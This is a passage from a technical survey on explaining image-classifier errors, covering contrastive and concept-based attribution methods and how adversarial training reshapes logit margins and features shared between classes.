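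They also tested photographs of scenes, where an ambiguous region should cover objects common to both kinds of scene, such as the walls and floor of a bedroom and a living room. The marked regions matched the correct ones much less closely here. Their overlap averaged 23.8% of their combined area when the difficulty score came from a second network trained jointly with the classifier.

Leaving out the difficulty map gave 23.3% on scenes, so the map added little there. Difficulty scores based on the network's probabilities gave 20.7% and 21.8%, worse than using none. Most of the performance seems to come from the two class maps.

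In one study, online workers saw a region and example pictures of five classes, and picked the two classes that the region fitted best. They chose the method's pair for 51.9% of its regions and for 26.3% of random crops of the same size. They agreed with each other on 59.4% of the method's regions and 33.7% of the random crops. The workers and the method therefore often found the same ambiguities, though the network and the workers may have relied on different attributes.

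In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) later simplified the choice of pairs by using all ten pairs among the top five classes. They also multiplied the maps of three classes at once. On birds, this gave higher precision than pairs at the same recall, perhaps because three similar species share many attributes and the third map makes those attributes harder to miss.

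They also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and the regions became less accurate, so the method does not just trace the bird's outline regardless of what the network has learned. But the names of the shared attributes come from the people who labeled the dataset. If the method marks a gull's white belly, the network may have responded to the colour, the plain pattern or something nobody labeled.

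## Attributing an error to concepts that several classes share

The region a heatmap marks can contain several kinds of evidence. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, give the example of a snake. Masking the "snake body" and masking the "scaly texture" remove nearly the same pixels, so the drop in the score can't show which of the two the network relied on. The problem gets worse with two classes. A network might score basketball highly because of a ball's colour and volleyball highly because of its panels, and both heatmaps would still mark the same ball. A contrastive heatmap would show which class the ball supports more, but not which of its features are responsible.

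Concept-based methods divide a class score among concepts instead of pixels. If two classes use the same set of concepts, these methods can also divide the margin between their scores among those concepts.

### Splitting the margin by concept

Suppose the activations for a picture are roughly a sum of concept directions $v_i$, each multiplied by an amount $u_i$ that measures how much of the concept the picture contains:

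$$z(x) \approx \sum_i u_i(x)\, v_i$$

Putting this into the formula for the margin gives one term per concept:

$$F_a(x) - F_b(x) \approx b_a - b_b + \sum_i u_i(x)\,(W_a - W_b)\cdot v_i$$

Here $W_a$ is the list of weights for class $a$. Each term is the concept's contribution to the logit of $a$ minus its contribution to the logit of $b$. An invented example shows how this works for a basketball photograph that a network without biases classifies as volleyball:

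| Concept | Volleyball logit | Basketball logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Jerseys | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Volleyball net | 0.9 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Hoop | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | 5.4 | 4.9 | +0.5 |

The ball and the jerseys account for most of both logits but add only 0.1 to the margin. The error depends mainly on something that resembles a volleyball net and outweighs the hoop.

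Many methods extract a separate set of concepts for each class, which hides this sharing. One of them, CRAFT, would find a ball direction in volleyball pictures and another in basketball pictures, then rank each within its own set. A reader would see "ball" near the top of both lists but would not see that the two entries largely cancel. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied CRAFT to a basketball photograph that a network had mistaken for volleyball. A concept that looks like the floor appeared in both lists, and CRAFT did not connect the two entries.

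### Shared, one-sided and directly contrastive effects

*Contrastive Concept Importance* solves part of this problem by taking concepts from one class and measuring their effect on both logits. In the experiments, the concepts come from the target class, which is P in the question "why P rather than Q?".

The method collects a ResNet-50's activations just before the final layer for pictures of the target class. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds ten directions that can be added together in non-negative amounts to reproduce these activations as closely as possible. For a new picture, the method keeps the directions fixed and looks for the amounts that best reproduce the picture's activations.

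Integrated gradients then attributes the margin to these amounts, starting from a baseline where they are all zero. Since only a linear layer separates the concepts from the logits, each attribution equals the concept's term in the sum above. It has two parts:

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = P_i + Q_i, \qquad P_i = u_i\, W_a \cdot v_i, \qquad Q_i = -u_i\, W_b \cdot v_i$$

$P_i$ is the concept's support for the target class, and $Q_i$ is positive if the concept lowers the logit of the contrast class. A concept is shared if it raises both logits, like the ball in the table, with $P = 3.0$ and $Q = −2.8$. It is one-sided if it affects mainly one logit, like the hoop. It is directly contrastive if it raises one logit and lowers the other, like the net, or the harness for husky and wolf. The paper sets no numerical boundaries between these categories, so readers have to judge from the two values.

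The main example compares beagle with English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. One of the ten concepts extracted from beagle pictures strongly favours foxhound, which an ordinary ranking of beagle concepts wouldn't reveal. Another matters for beagle in general but much less for telling it apart from foxhound. Several of the important concepts raise both logits, so their effects partly cancel when the two classes are compared.

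The same ten concepts better separate beagle from Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagle less often. Several raise the beagle logit but barely raise the ridgeback logit or slightly lower it. This suggests that the network may confuse beagles with foxhounds because it has less evidence to distinguish them. But these values are averages over pictures that the network classified as beagles, so they describe how it generally separates the classes. Explaining a particular error requires the values for that picture.

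To test the rankings, *Contrastive Concept Importance* removes the top two concepts for each of 202 class pairs by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along those concepts' directions. This moved the margin further in the expected direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the contrast class. A contrastive method should help most with these concepts, because a ranking for beagle alone cannot identify evidence for foxhound.

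Another experiment asks whether the concepts reflect the semantic structure of the ImageNet classes. For 12 target classes, it chooses contrast classes that are progressively farther away in WordNet and again removes the top two concepts. It then compares the change in the margin between the two classes with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else:

$$S = \frac{|\Delta \text{ class margin}|}{|\Delta \text{ class margin}| + |\Delta \text{ group margin}|}$$

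A value near 0.5 means that the margin between the two classes and the evidence for the group changed by about the same amount. For beagle and foxhound, the value was low when the group was dogs or carnivores. Removing the two concepts that were supposed to separate the breeds therefore changed the evidence for dogs in general more than the margin between the breeds. Across the target classes, the values tended to rise with more distant contrast classes and broader groups.

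The network's use of these concepts thus roughly follows the hierarchy, but almost any dog concept would produce some of this pattern. Removing a dog concept affects the beagle and foxhound logits similarly, so the margin between them changes much less than the margin between beagle and a vehicle. The result for the two breeds is more informative because it suggests that ten concepts are too few to isolate what separates very similar classes.

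Using only the target class's concepts is a particular problem when explaining errors, because the explanation may leave out evidence for the true class. If the network mistakes a foxhound for a beagle, for example, concepts from beagle pictures may not capture features typical of foxhounds. *Contrastive Concept Importance* lists a concept dictionary shared by all classes as future work.

### Contributions that add up to the logit

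FaCT has such a dictionary and builds its concepts into the network. It starts with a B-cos network, which has no biases and replaces the usual ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its weighted sum by a factor that depends on the angle between its weights and its input. These factors are fixed for any one picture, so a stack of layers amounts to multiplying the input by a single matrix, which differs from picture to picture.

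Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers. This is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the last block of their DenseNet-121, the dictionary has 16,384 concepts, and at most 16 can be active at each position in the picture. The remaining layers receive only the rewritten activations, so the logits depend on nothing but the concepts. If $U_{p,k}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $p$, the logit of class $c$ is

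$$F_c(x) = \sum_k \sum_p \tilde W^{c}_{p,k}(U)\, U_{p,k}$$

The inner sum is the contribution of concept $k$ to class $c$. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, with no reconstruction error, because the network uses the reconstruction itself. Adding the autoencoder lowers the B-cos networks' ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

Although the contributions sum exactly to the logit, removing a concept may not lower the logit by that concept's contribution, because the multipliers $\tilde W$ depend on all the active concepts and can change when one disappears. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of contribution, on eight pictures from each of 50 classes. The top logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, a measure based on random perturbations. In early layers, a few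 concepts that were active in every picture caused much of the drop, but the contributions still gave the best ordering when these concepts were exempt from deletion. The test didn't measure the margin between two confused classes.

They also explained why the DenseNet classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to the logits for both sports: the ball, the jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Of the other two concepts they show, one contributed only to volleyball and the other only to basketball. The pictures that activate the jersey concept most strongly include both sports. Unlike two separate heatmaps, the shared concepts explain why both scores were high and connect the confusion to features that the sports have in common.

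It is less clear why volleyball won. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues express each concept's contribution to a class's logit as a percentage of all the positive contributions to that logit. Subtracting one class's percentages from another's doesn't give the margin between their logits, because the two totals may differ. A shared concept may also favour one class, as the fur favoured wolf over husky. FaCT already computes the raw contributions, so subtracting those for each concept would show how much it added to or took from volleyball's lead.

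### A small set of features that keeps the prediction

FaCT, like CHiQPM, explains only its own predictions, but VisionLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, works on existing networks. VisionLogic uses the activations that feed the final layer, so it needs no dictionary. To find the smallest set of top-contributing features that reproduces a prediction, it adds each feature's contributions to the logits of all classes, one feature at a time, starting with the feature that contributes most to the predicted class. It stops as soon as that class has the highest logit. The final layer would then give the same prediction with all other activations set to zero.

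The sets are small, with a median of one feature per picture in ResNet-50, three in ViT-B/16, four in ConvNeXt-Base and seven in Swin-T. Many features were active in far more pictures than they were selected for. In one ConvNeXt class, a feature was active in 93% of the pictures but selected for only 9%.

The test against every competitor helps explain errors because the true class is always one of the competitors. But the procedure adds features in order of their support for the predicted class, regardless of how well they separate it from the other classes. For the wolf with a harness, it would select the fur first and then the harness, although the fur favoured wolf. The selected features are sufficient for the prediction, but a reader still has to compare the classes' weights to see which features produced the error.

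Geng and colleagues find what a feature responds to by blurring parts of the picture until the feature's activation falls below a threshold. The threshold is the lowest activation at which the method selected the feature for that class in training pictures. They use a heatmap for the feature to choose where to blur. In 100 pictures, this brought the activation below the threshold for 89.9% of the selected features in ResNet-50, but blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same size did so for 81.4%. The successful guided regions covered a median of 46.3% of the picture. The blurring confirms that the region contains something the feature depends on, but for this network the region is often too large to identify what that is.

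VisionLogic was also tested in a study with 465 participants, who saw example pictures with or without explanations and then predicted the network's output on new pictures. For huskies and wolves, where the aim was to detect a bias, participants who saw VisionLogic's explanations were 25% more accurate than those who saw none. For kit foxes and red foxes, chosen to represent failure cases, they were 2% less accurate, and none of the other explanation methods helped either.

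### Concept routes and verbal explanations

The methods described so far mostly explain a decision using concepts near the end of the network. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) traces concepts through several layers. Kim and colleagues cluster the activations in each layer of a ResNet-50 and use the cluster centres as concepts for all classes. They then use integrated gradients to estimate how much each concept contributes to concepts in later layers, and draw the strongest links as a graph.

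In one example, the network classified a tiger cat as a boxer, a breed of dog. The graph has two main routes. One starts in the lower half of the picture and leads through striped faces and legs to concepts for tiger cat and tiger. The other starts in the upper half and leads to boxer. A photograph containing both animals would produce the same pattern, so this error is probably more like the horse in front of a trailer than the screwdriver and the syringe. Kim and colleagues checked their links by deleting and inserting concepts in 100 pictures. This supports the links in general, but the diagnosis of the tiger cat is a single example. Removing the boxer route and checking whether tiger cat becomes the top class would test that diagnosis directly.

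Yamauchi and colleagues explain predictions in words. Their method, FaithTrace, learns a linear map from the classifier's features to those of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space. For each candidate phrase, it finds the direction $\hat v_t$ in which the classifier's features would have to move to match the phrase better. The phrase's score is the rate at which the predicted logit rises in that direction:

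$$\nabla_z F_c \cdot \hat v_t$$

The method ranks about 130 phrases. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the class name and the picture.

The FaithTrace evaluation used 100 misclassified images for each of five networks and kept the top three phrases for each image. At most 2% of these phrases had a direction that lowered the predicted class's logit, compared with 18% to 62% for two earlier methods. This comparison is partly circular because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity. A less direct test moved the features by larger steps and measured the predicted class's lead over its strongest competitor, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. FaithTrace also did best on this test for all five networks, although the steps followed the same directions.

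One of the errors was a jay classified as a little blue heron. The earlier methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which fit many birds. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. The background is a plausible cause of the error, but the score covers only the heron logit. Using the gradient of the margin, $\nabla_z (F_{\text{heron}} - F_{\text{jay}}) \cdot \hat v_t$, would cover both logits. The candidate phrases would also have to include some written for jay, since the current ones all describe the predicted class.

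### Testing concepts with image crops

If an explanation has found the concepts that matter for a class, combining examples of them should make the network predict that class. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested this in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. For each ImageNet class, they took up to 60 pictures that the network assigned to it and kept the activations that supported the class, weighted by their attribution. They reduced these to six concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation. They then found the image crop that best matched each concept, stacked the six crops into one picture and ran the network on it.

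In the stricter version, the crops could come only from pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. For basketball, the network had classified the six source pictures as balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, but it classified the stack of crops as basketball.

The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using concepts from the last convolutional layer:

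| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts the class, crops from any picture | 94.1% | 72.8% |
| Network predicts the class, crops only from pictures assigned to other classes | 71.0% | 42.9% |
| Mean probability of the class in the stricter test | 0.619 | 0.190 |

With 1000 classes, 71% is far too high to be due to chance. The crops often contain enough evidence for the class, even without a complete object and when the network assigned each source picture to another class. But the test doesn't show that the same evidence determined the prediction for any real photograph. A stack of crops is also a very unusual input, and the result depends on the layer. With concepts from an earlier layer, the stricter test succeeded for only 30.0% of classes in the standard network and 14.0% in the robust one.

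The robust network could have lower figures even if its explanations are no worse. Herdt and Otero Baguer point out that the procedure also works as an attack, since it builds a misleading image from parts of other classes. A network trained to resist small perturbations may also resist this attack, or it may need more of the object than a few crops provide. Adversarial training can also change which features the classes share.

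These percentages come from tests of single-class explanations. Herdt and Otero Baguer use a separate method to contrast two classes. They train a linear classifier to separate activations that support class A from those that support class B, then extract six concepts from the activations on A's side. To test the direction the classifier found, they moved the activations of class B pictures towards class A. The robust network switched to A, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 79.5% of class pairs, and the standard network did so for 34.3%.

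The robust network did worse with the crops but much better in the test of the contrastive method. The two tests measure different things. Moving internal activations doesn't require that any picture could produce the new values. The ten step sizes were also the same for every network, even though the scale of the activations may differ between networks. Herdt and Otero Baguer chose the pairs at random, so most were probably much less similar than beagle and foxhound.

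The comparison of Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies is closer to a typical error. In the robust network, the separate explanations of the two breeds looked almost the same, both showing noses, eyes, ears and fur. The network gave the stacked malamute crops a malamute probability of only 0.14 and classified them as an Eskimo dog. With crops from the contrastive method, that probability rose to 0.50. The new concepts for malamute included grass, dogs' feet on grass and what looked like the tops of human heads.

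### Are these the network's own concepts?

People name the concepts after looking at examples, and the names may be wrong. Herdt and Otero Baguer found a case in a network that detects tumours in tissue samples. The crops for several concepts showed islands of tumour, but the pictures they generated to activate those concepts showed the edges of the islands, each facing a particular direction. Someone who had seen only the crops would probably have named the concepts "tumour".

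A single feature can also respond to different things. Geng and colleagues found a feature in ResNet-50 that responds to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. Calling it "fox ears" would be reasonable when explaining an image of a fox, but misleading if the network had misclassified a church.

Automatic naming doesn't remove the problem. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a tool that matches concepts to common English words, and chose the best of its top three suggestions for each concept in the basketball photograph. The ball was labelled "balls" and the jerseys "jerseys", but the person in a sports shirt was labelled "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". The researchers also asked 38 people to rate how interpretable 200 randomly chosen concepts were. The ratings were much higher than for the network's ordinary channels, though some concepts still scored poorly.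 The researchers acknowledge that a faithful concept may not be interpretable.

More fundamentally, the network may not use the extracted directions as units at all. Factorisation and clustering always return some directions, and these only partly reproduce the activations. In the last block of the ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues studied, the part that their concepts did not reproduce was about half as long as the original activation vector, and in one earlier layer it was about two thirds as long. Evidence in that part can affect the margin without appearing in the explanation.

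FaCT avoids this by making the network compute with the concepts, although a different training run could produce a different dictionary. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with different sparsity settings and found stability scores of 0.70 and 0.76 in two layers of the DenseNet, so many, but not all, of the concepts recur. VisionLogic uses the network's existing features, which are part of its computation but can be harder to name. *Contrastive Concept Importance* also intervenes on the original activations, and the order and direction of the effects held up, but the paper advises caution about their exact size.

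None of these replies shows that a name is right. Testing a name requires changing the named thing in the picture and checking whether the prediction changes. Herdt and Otero Baguer did this for the human heads that seemed to favour malamute. They pasted a person into the corner of 60 pictures that the robust network had classified as huskies. The average probability of husky fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of malamute rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch of the same shape lowered husky only to 0.342 and lowered malamute to 0.189, so covering part of the picture doesn't alone explain the shift. They used only one person, cut from a picture that the network had classified as a malamute, so the test would have to be repeated with other people to show whether "human" is the right name.

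## How adversarial training changes class scores and shared features

For most photographs, a standard model gives the classes below the top one almost no probability. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy, measured the top class's lead over the runner-up in three ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 the median lead was 14.4 logits, which makes the top class nearly two million times as probable as the second. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the median was 5.5, and a tenth of the images had a lead of 0.7 or less.

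Adversarial training makes the top logit's lead over the runner-up much smaller. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial training. The standard networks classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, but none under attack. The adversarially trained networks classified 74.0% and 49.1% correctly, and 41.5% and 19.3% under attack. Their highest logits were lower on average than those of the standard networks, and their leads clustered near zero, with few above 5. With a lead of 2, the runner-up has more than a tenth of the top class's probability.

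Robust networks typically have small leads, but a small lead doesn't protect an image from attack. Within a robust network, the images with the largest leads were the most likely to keep their correct class when attacked.

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures and found the same tendency. The robust models were generally less confident, both when right and when wrong. But two architectures gave unusually low confidence with either kind of training, so evenly spread scores don't prove that a model is robust.

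They also report a mean calibration error on CIFAR-10 of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for standard ones. Calibration error usually means the average difference between confidence and accuracy, and 0.67 is far too high for networks that are confident and mostly right. The finding that robust models are better calibrated is probably more reliable than the reported size of the difference.

Lower confidence is most useful if the network is less confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on an adversarially trained network that classified 85.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one had the higher confidence about 87% of the time, and 78% under attack.

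### Why the margins shrink

Part of the reason is the training loss, which is $-\ln P_y$ for an image of class $y$. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The loss is 11.5 if the true class has a probability of 0.00001, but 0.7 if it has a probability of 0.5. A standard network makes almost no mistakes on its training images by the end of training, so large margins add little to its loss. The robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still misclassified 19.6% of its unaltered training images at the stage that Seguin and colleagues studied, and presumably more of the altered ones. Large margins on those images would have greatly increased its loss.

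Seguin and colleagues give a more technical argument, based on what an attack does to a large margin. They replace the logits of each training image with an idealised set that has the same highest logit, and choose the other logits to minimise the loss. For a correctly classified image, all the other logits come out equal. They then estimate how a weak, one-step attack changes the lead $g$ of the true class:

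$$\Delta g \approx -(1-e)\,\Omega_{\text{right}}\; g_{\text{right}}^2 \;-\; e\,\Omega_{\text{wrong}}\; g_{\text{wrong}}^2 \;-\; \dots$$

Here $e$ is the share of training images that the network misclassifies, $g_{\text{right}}$ is the typical lead of the true class on images it gets right, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ is the typical lead of the wrong class over the true one on images it gets wrong. The factors $\Omega$ are never negative and depend on the attack's strength and the training images. The dots stand for another negative term from the misclassified images.

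Because the formula squares the typical lead, an attack removes a larger proportion of a larger lead. If an attack reduces a typical lead of 2 by 0.4, the same attack on a network with a typical lead of 8 would reduce it by 6.4, leaving 1.6 in both cases. In this approximation, the second network gains nothing from its larger lead. The typical lead describes a whole network, so this doesn't contradict the finding that, within one robust network, images with larger leads survive more attacks.

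The derivation depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that logits respond linearly to the attack, and it estimates this response from a linear map between pixels and logits instead of from the network itself. It also implies that the idealised solution for a misclassified image exists only if the highest logit exceeds 3.5. Seguin and colleagues point out that the average highest logit in their robust networks is close to 3.5, but this match may be a coincidence, because a lower limit for misclassified images doesn't predict the average for all images.

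### The order of the lower-ranked classes

Seguin and colleagues also tested whether the lower scores predict which error a network will make. For each class, they averaged the logits of the images that the network classified correctly and ranked the other classes by these averages. When the network misclassified a frog, for example, its answer tended to be near the top of the ranking for frogs. This was true of both standard and robust networks, with and without an attack. The wrong answers of standard networks were often the second class in the ranking, while those of robust networks were spread over slightly more classes.

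*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found a similar pattern when images altered to fool one network were used to attack another. The wrong class often already had a high score for the original image. It was among the top three classes in about 60% of errors and among the top five in about 70%.

Rankings averaged over a class don't show whether a network ranks the classes differently for each frog. To test this, Seguin and colleagues compared the ranked lists of two networks using average overlap. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the top $i$ classes in two lists, the overlap down to rank $k$ is

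$$\mathrm{AO}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{i}$$

For the lists frog, cat, bird and frog, bird, deer, the three fractions are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, so the overlap is 0.72.

On CIFAR-10, robust networks trained from different random starting points produced similar lists for the same image, while a robust and a standard network agreed much less. Seguin and colleagues then compared lists for different images of the same class, and these overlapped less between robust networks than between standard ones. A robust network's list therefore depends more on the individual image than a standard network's list, which tends to be much the same for every frog.

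The evidence from CIFAR-100 is weaker. Standard networks agreed with each other more than robust ones did over roughly the first ten ranks, which matter most for explanations. But comparing different images of the same class again reduced the overlap more for robust networks than for standard ones.

Another experiment shows that the order of the classes is important for robustness. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks, called students, to reproduce a robust network's logits on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The students never trained on attacked images, so any robustness had to come from the logits. Changing the logits showed which parts of them mattered:

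| What the student learns to reproduce | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All the robust network's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| The highest logit, with the other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, but with the robust network's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust network's values in a standard network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Keeping the top three logits in place preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and preserving 99% required the top seven. In the last row, the student learned from scores that were the right size, with small leads, but assigned to the wrong classes, and it had no robustness. Correcting the robust network's mistakes also removed nearly all the robustness, which suggests that its errors contain useful information about how the classes relate.

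The lower-ranked scores of a robust model are therefore worth more attention when explaining an error. In a standard model, the third to fifth classes often have negligible probabilities, and their order may reflect the predicted class more than the particular photograph. In a robust model, these classes are more likely to reflect something in the photograph. However, these results describe networks as a whole, and the fifth-ranked class for a single image may still have no meaningful connection to that image.

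### Wheels, cars and trucks

Classes ranked below the top one can score high because several classes share features. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measure how much a robust model relies on such features. They alter the test images of each class $i$ with an attack, then compute each feature's contribution to the logit of that class, $W_{ij} z_j(x)$. These contributions form a vector for each image, which they average over the class. They define the similarity of two classes as the cosine similarity of their average vectors, the same measure that Filus and colleagues applied to the weights alone.

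The similarity is high when the features that support "car" in pictures of cars also support "truck" in pictures of trucks. The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive values over all pairs of different classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, counting both orders, so a CAS of 9 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.1.

The main example is wheels, which don't help a network tell a car from a truck but are good evidence against the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose that, in a photograph of a car, the wheels add 3 to the logits of both car and truck, the roof adds 3 to the car logit alone, and all other contributions are zero. The probability of car is 0.93.

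If training moves the weight from the wheels to the roof, so that the roof adds 6 to the score of car, the probability of car rises to 0.98 and the loss falls. If an attack then cancels the evidence from the roof, this network gives every class 0.10, while a network that still uses the wheels gives car and truck 0.42 each. Using the shared feature gives a slightly higher loss on the unaltered image, because it also raises the score of truck, but the probability of car falls less when other evidence fails.

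In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images typically peaks and then declines, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. To explain this robust overfitting, Wei and colleagues propose that a network first learns both shared and class-specific features because both reduce the loss. They think shared features later limit further reduction because these features also raise the scores of wrong classes, so the network comes to rely on class-specific features and memorised images.

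An 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) was most robust at epoch 108. The table gives CAS and accuracy under attack for this perturbation budget and two larger ones.

| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 / 36.9% | 15.6 / 29.8% | 14.4 / 23.8% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 / 47.8% | 18.9 / 38.7% | 17.5 / 31.3% |
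| Last epoch | 9.0 / 42.5% | 8.7 / 34.1% | 8.4 / 28.1% |

CAS rises and falls with robustness. The same pattern appeared on two datasets with more classes, with the $\ell_2$ norm, and with a vision transformer. Networks trained with the larger budgets learned fewer shared features at first and lost fewer later, and their robustness also declined less. With a small budget of 2/255, there was little robust overfitting and CAS changed little.

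Shared features can't be the whole explanation, because the networks had a lower CAS at the last epoch than at epoch 10 but were more robust. The experiments also didn't remove shared features while holding everything else fixed, so they show only that shared features and robustness decline together, not that one causes the other.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the change with Grad-CAM heatmaps for an image of a car that the network, under attack, classified correctly at its most robust epoch but misclassified at its last. The earlier heatmap covers much of the car, including a wheel, while the later one marks only the rounded roof. Similar examples show the later network relying on a horse's mane or a deer's antlers. Wei and colleagues chose these examples because the network's answer changed from correct to wrong, so the heatmaps are more useful for explaining the hypothesis than for testing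 it.

The hypothesis could also explain why soft labels help adversarial training. An ordinary label assigns a probability of 1 to car and 0 to everything else, so any score for truck adds to the loss. A soft label, usually taken from another network's output, might assign 0.1 to truck, so the network can keep using the wheels with a smaller penalty. When Wei and colleagues trained with soft labels, CAS and robustness changed little between the best epoch and the last.

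At their best, robust networks had a much higher CAS than standard networks. But Wei and colleagues measured CAS on attacked images for the robust networks and on unaltered images for the standard ones, so part of the difference may come from the images.

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) provide separate evidence for shared features. They removed a network's nonlinear parts, such as ReLUs, which leaves a linear map with one list of pixel weights per class. In robust networks trained on CIFAR-10, these lists were similar among the six animals and among the four vehicles, but nearly opposite between the two groups. This pattern was much weaker in standard networks. The average features of related classes were also closer together in the original robust networks, so the grouping doesn't come only from removing the nonlinear parts.

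In a robust model, the heatmap for one class may thus contain more evidence that also supports competing classes, so a contrastive attribution would have more to remove. This depends on when training stopped, and checkpoints from the best and last epochs of the same training run could yield quite different explanations for the same photograph of a car.

### Shared features in a three-class model

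Wei and colleagues support their hypothesis with a small mathematical model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Features that belong to an image's class have random values with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and all other features are zero. The network gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones.

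For an image of class 1, let $E$ be the value of its own feature, $S_{12}$ the feature it shares with class 2, and $S_{13}$ the feature it shares with class 3. The logits are

$$F_1 = w_1 E + w_2(S_{12} + S_{13}), \qquad F_2 = w_2 S_{12}, \qquad F_3 = w_2 S_{13}$$

The margin between classes 1 and 2 is $w_1 E + w_2 S_{13}$. The feature these two classes share cancels, as wheels would for cars and trucks. The feature that class 1 shares with class 3, $S_{13}$, helps separate class 1 from class 2.

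An attack can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$. It can lower the features that support class 1 and raise the corresponding ones for its competitor, which reduces the margin to

$$w_1(E - 2\epsilon) + w_2(S_{13} - 2\epsilon)$$

The training loss is the negative of the smaller of the two margins, plus a penalty on large weights. Shared features therefore help only as much as the smaller of $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$, whose mean is $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Training keeps $w_2$ above zero only if this mean exceeds $2\epsilon$, or

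$$\epsilon < \epsilon_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

Class-specific features survive up to $\epsilon = \mu/2$, a higher threshold than the one for shared features. This reproduces the first theorem of Wei and colleagues, which states that adversarial training removes shared features first as $\epsilon$ grows. Another theorem shows that soft labels raise the threshold for shared features, because they reward the network for giving the other classes some score.

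Wei and colleagues also prove that more weight on shared features, up to $w_2 = w_1$, makes the true class more likely to beat another class under attack. The result concerns one competitor at a time, but the true class has to beat both for the prediction to be correct, so the result doesn't establish that training discards features it should have kept.

The difference matters exactly when training drops the shared features. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the threshold $\epsilon_0$ is 0.36, so training sets $w_2$ to zero. The true class then outscores both competitors 66% of the time. With $w_2 = w_1$, it outscores any given competitor 71% of the time but both only 57% of the time. Whenever $\epsilon > \epsilon_0$, adding a little weight to the shared features lowers the chance of a correct prediction. The model explains why a larger budget favours class-specific features,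 but it doesn't show that dropping shared features causes the loss of robustness in real networks.

### The representation or the decision boundary

An error can come from the features a network extracts (its representation) or from how the final layer weighs them. The final layer's weights and biases determine the decision boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a generator to reconstruct small ImageNet photographs from only their 1000 logits and random noise. The reconstructions preserved colours, textures and much of the layout. When four people compared reconstructions from a robust and a standard ResNet-152 for 64 images, they chose the robust model's as closer to the original 76.5% of the time.

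The robust network's misclassified images also produced faithful reconstructions, which generally didn't look like the wrongly predicted class. If the network had mistaken a dog for a cat because its features described a cat, one might expect the reconstruction to look like a cat. Teterwak and colleagues therefore concluded that the representation was sound and that the errors came from flawed decision boundaries.

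This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The generator works from the logits, which the final layer computes from the features, so the experiment doesn't separate the two parts. The generator is also a deep network and may recover details that a linear layer cannot use. And a reconstruction can look right without preserving the details that distinguish similar classes, such as the two kinds of desert snake that ImageNet annotators found hard to tell apart.

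Teterwak and colleagues also ran reconstructions back through the classifier, using 500 images from 50 classes. The robust network gave the reconstruction the same class as the original for 54% of the correctly classified images but only 35% of the misclassified ones. For the standard network, the figures were 49% and 30%. The reconstructions of misclassified images look faithful but more often lose the information that determined the prediction. This doesn't prove that the representation was at fault, since misclassified images may have smaller margins, so that a slight change could flip the prediction.

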